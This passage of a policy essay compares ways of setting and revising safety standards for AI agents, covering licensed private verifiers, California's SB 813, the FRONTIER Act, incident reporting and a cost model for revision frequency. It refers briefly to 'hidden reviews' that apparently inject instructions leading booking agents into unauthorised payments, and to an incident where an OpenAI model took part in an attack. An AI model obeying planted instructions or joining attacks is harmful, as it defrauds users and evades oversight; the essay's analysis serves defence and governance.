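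The main objection is that firms with this power rarely use it against themselves. A model provider may also sell its own agents, so it can profit from a security rule that shuts out a competitor's agent. Companies can also escape a provider's rules by running an openly available model on their own computers. Spreading the power among different firms helps with both problems. A bank can refuse any unconfirmed payment, whoever made the agent and whatever model it uses, and it has less reason to favour one agent over another. But a bank can't tell whether an agent has leaked its user's medical records.

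### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose a market in regulation, which they first presented in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government sets target outcomes and licenses several private regulators. AI companies must hire one but can choose which, and can switch. Each regulator sets requirements for its clients, checks that they comply and may collect fines. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how safe their clients are, because a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence.

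The aim is to attract engineers and investors to the work of controlling AI, which Hadfield and Clark think government agencies will never do on the necessary scale. Elected governments would still make the value judgements that ISO committees now make, such as how many accidents are acceptable.

A government might allow purchasing agents one unauthorised payment per million. One private regulator could add the hidden reviews to its tests overnight, and another could watch its clients' payments for odd bookings. In Hadfield and Clark's own example, a government expert group would license firms that attack models to see if they would help someone make biological weapons, and would demand more of these firms as attack methods improved.

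Companies that pay a private regulator may expect leniency in return. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the US aviation regulator's weak oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. They argue that a government can watch five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies, and that competitors have an incentive to expose cheats. They concede that the design can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

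They also warn that two or three AI companies are too few to support a competitive market. This could become a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to hire a licensed verifier only if they have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

#### From California to Congress

The advocacy group Fathom promoted a version of this idea under the name "independent verification organisations". Fathom argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, whereas writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act for much the same reason.

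Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a plan in which companies would volunteer for certification and get some protection from lawsuits in return. A California bill along these lines, SB 813, stalled in 2025 and became law in a weaker form on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies still don't have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The state must regularly revise its criteria for verifiers, but has until 1 January 2028 to publish the first ones. At METR's four-month rate, the length of tasks that agents can complete would double almost four times between the signing and that deadline.

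Other states are moving towards verifiers. Connecticut's legislature has approved a voluntary pilot, a Minnesota bill would license verifiers, and Virginia ordered a study of whether to license them.

The FRONTIER Act would be compulsory but no quicker. Developers could wait about 18 months after the law passed before hiring a verifier, even if the first licence were issued on the day the licensing rules were due. The bill would then require a report at least every six months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

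#### The dispute over licences

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators, allow AI companies to pay them and forbid payment that depends on the result. But evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

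Hadfield and Clark rely on licences to prevent this. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws, which is a separate issue.

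There is a reasonable case for registering evaluators rather than licensing them. Few organisations can test the most capable models, and slow licensing could leave companies with no evaluator to hire. Established evaluators might also lobby for requirements that keep newcomers out.

A licence gives an evaluator more to lose by going easy on a client. Suppose going easy would earn it an extra $1 million, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million in future fees. Going easy is then profitable unless the government catches it more than 5% of the time. An evaluator that only had to register would risk little more than its reputation. That may be a weak deterrent, since TRUSTe stayed in business for years while certifying sites that were worse than average. But a licence deters nobody unless the government checks evaluators' work, and those checks need the same scarce experts.

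### Revision after incidents

Aviation and software security both have systems for learning from failures. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an honest mistake reported within ten days. When a crash or a series of reports reveals a fault in a type of aircraft, the regulator can order every owner to fix it. In software, someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the maker first and publishes the details once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Public catalogues give each vulnerability a number, so everyone can check whether they have fixed it.

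The hidden reviews fit the software model well. The researcher would report the trick to a central office, which would warn agent makers, publish a test for it after a few weeks and start revising the rule. The fix would be less certain to work than one in ordinary software, because attackers can reword their instructions.

Legislators have begun to require reports. An earlier draft of the federal bill gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. The hidden reviews might not count as a critical safety incident, because the act's definition covers stolen models, loss of control, models that deceive their developers, and harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. At $300 a room, criminals would need more than three million bookings to reach $1 billion. The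 office receiving the reports would keep them confidential and publish only a yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2028, which is too late and too vague for other companies to act on.

Standards that respond to incidents may not be written until somebody gets hurt, and even a quick response can be the wrong one. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the aviation regulator took nine days to order new instructions for pilots, but the faulty software stayed in the aircraft and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later. Collecting reports of near misses and researchers' findings makes it possible to act before anyone is harmed, and treating the first rule as temporary leaves time to investigate properly.

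Investigations also need independence and money. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, an attack in which an OpenAI model took part, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. OpenAI supplied the credits free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the one involved. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that the incident prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam to propose that the bill cover how developers contain their models.

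### Comparing the designs with existing processes

In the table, M marks an entry based on a measurement, sometimes of a single case. C marks an inference from cases or from how an existing process works, and A marks a point supported only by argument.

| Process | First version | Revision interval | Proof by implementation | Adversarial testing | Breadth of participation | Enforcement | Retirement of old rules |
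|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal bodies | 3 to 7 years (M) | Up to 5 years or more (C) | Not required (C) | Not required (C) | Many countries, few small groups (C) | Strong if law cites the standard (C) | Slow (C) |
| IETF | About 3 years (M) | Irregular (C) | Expected, seldom required (C) | Good when researchers volunteer (C) | Open, but mostly companies (M) | None of its own (C) | Slow (M) |
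| Living standards | Weeks to months (C) | Days to weeks (C) | Two browser makers must support a feature (C) | Not systematic (C) | Anyone comments, browser makers decide (C) | Strong, through updates (C) | Quick if browser makers agree (C) |
| Open-source foundations | Months (C) | About 5 months for MCP (M) | Required for MCP (C) | Not required (C) | Anyone comments, maintainers decide (C) | Weak (M) | Quick in the text, slow in use (C) |
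| Duties with annexes | 6 months or more (A) | As often as the agency acts (A) | Optional (A) | Optional (A) | Public comment (C) | Strong (C) | Agency replaces the annex (A) |
| Provisional standards | Several months (A) | Set by expiry date (A) | Required (C) | Required (C) | Depends on the host (A) | Needs outside help (A) | Automatic (C) |
| Firms that control access | Days to months (C) | Whenever the firm likes (C) | Firm's own product (C) | Varies (A) | Narrow (C) | Strong over others (C) | Quick (C) |
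| Licensed verifiers | 18 months or more (A) | Each verifier decides (A) | Methods must work on real systems (A) | Likely (A) | Public sets goals, firms set methods (A) | Depends on checks by government (C) | Each verifier decides (A) |
| Incident reports | After a failure (C) | Irregular (C) | Optional (A) | By real attackers (C) | Anyone can report (C) | Needs a regulator (C) | Weak (A) |

Most of the measurements are of existing organisations. The five designs score well mainly on points their supporters have argued or borrowed from other fields, so a good score for a design is weaker evidence than a poor score for ISO.

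Incident reporting gets a low mark for retiring old rules because a failure gives people a reason to add a rule, but nobody files a report when a rule has become pointless.

### The case against constant revision

Every new edition costs money, because companies have to read it, change their agents and repeat their tests. If this costs a company *c* each time, and each month of a rule's age adds *h* to the harm done per month, then revising every *R* months costs

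*c*/*R* + *hR*/2

per month. The total is lowest when *R* = √(2*c*/*h*).

With invented figures of $20,000 for *c* and $1,000 for *h*, the best interval between revisions is 6.3 months, at a total cost of about $6,300 a month. Revising every month would raise that monthly cost to $20,500, and revising every five years would raise it to about $30,300.

The best interval also depends on company size. A small firm may pay the same $20,000 for each edition as a large one, but its agent has fewer users to harm. The best interval is 20 months for a small firm with an *h* of $100 and two months for a large company with an *h* of $10,000. A committee full of large companies could choose two months in good faith and leave small competitors with ten times as many editions as is best for them.

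The FRONTIER Act exempts small firms, which spares them the cost but doesn't protect their customers, since hidden instructions work on a small company's agent too. Reducing the cost of complying with each edition of a standard is more promising. If each revision came as automated tests and cost $200 to deal with, the best interval between revisions in the $1,000 example would fall to about 19 days. California's law requires the state, where practicable, to accept audits that companies have already done for similar rules. Hadfield and Clark hope that several countries will license the same private regulators, so that a company can satisfy all of those countries with one set of checks.

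Frequent revisions also make audit results harder to compare. Suppose certificates last a year, companies apply at different times, and each certificate covers the version of the standard in force when it was issued. If the standard changes every three months, on average only one valid certificate in eight is for the current version, compared with half if it changes yearly. With three-monthly changes, a customer comparing two agents would usually be looking at results from different tests. Regulators would have a similar problem with a verifier's six-monthly reports.

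Frequent revision also gives more influence to people who can always be present. If each proposal is open for comment for only a week, a consumer group whose board meets once a month will miss most of them. California's working groups on verification must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the state consults consumer and labour organisations only "as appropriate".

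These arguments apply to routine changes more than to emergencies. Once criminals start using the hidden reviews, an outdated rule does much more harm. If *h* rose to $500,000, the best interval would be about nine days, even at $20,000 per revision. A standards body could therefore make routine changes on one or two fixed dates a year and issue emergency changes only for attacks already in use. Fixed dates would help small firms, auditors and volunteers to plan. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an emergency, and a company that wanted to avoid a long public debate would have a reason to call its own proposal an emergency.
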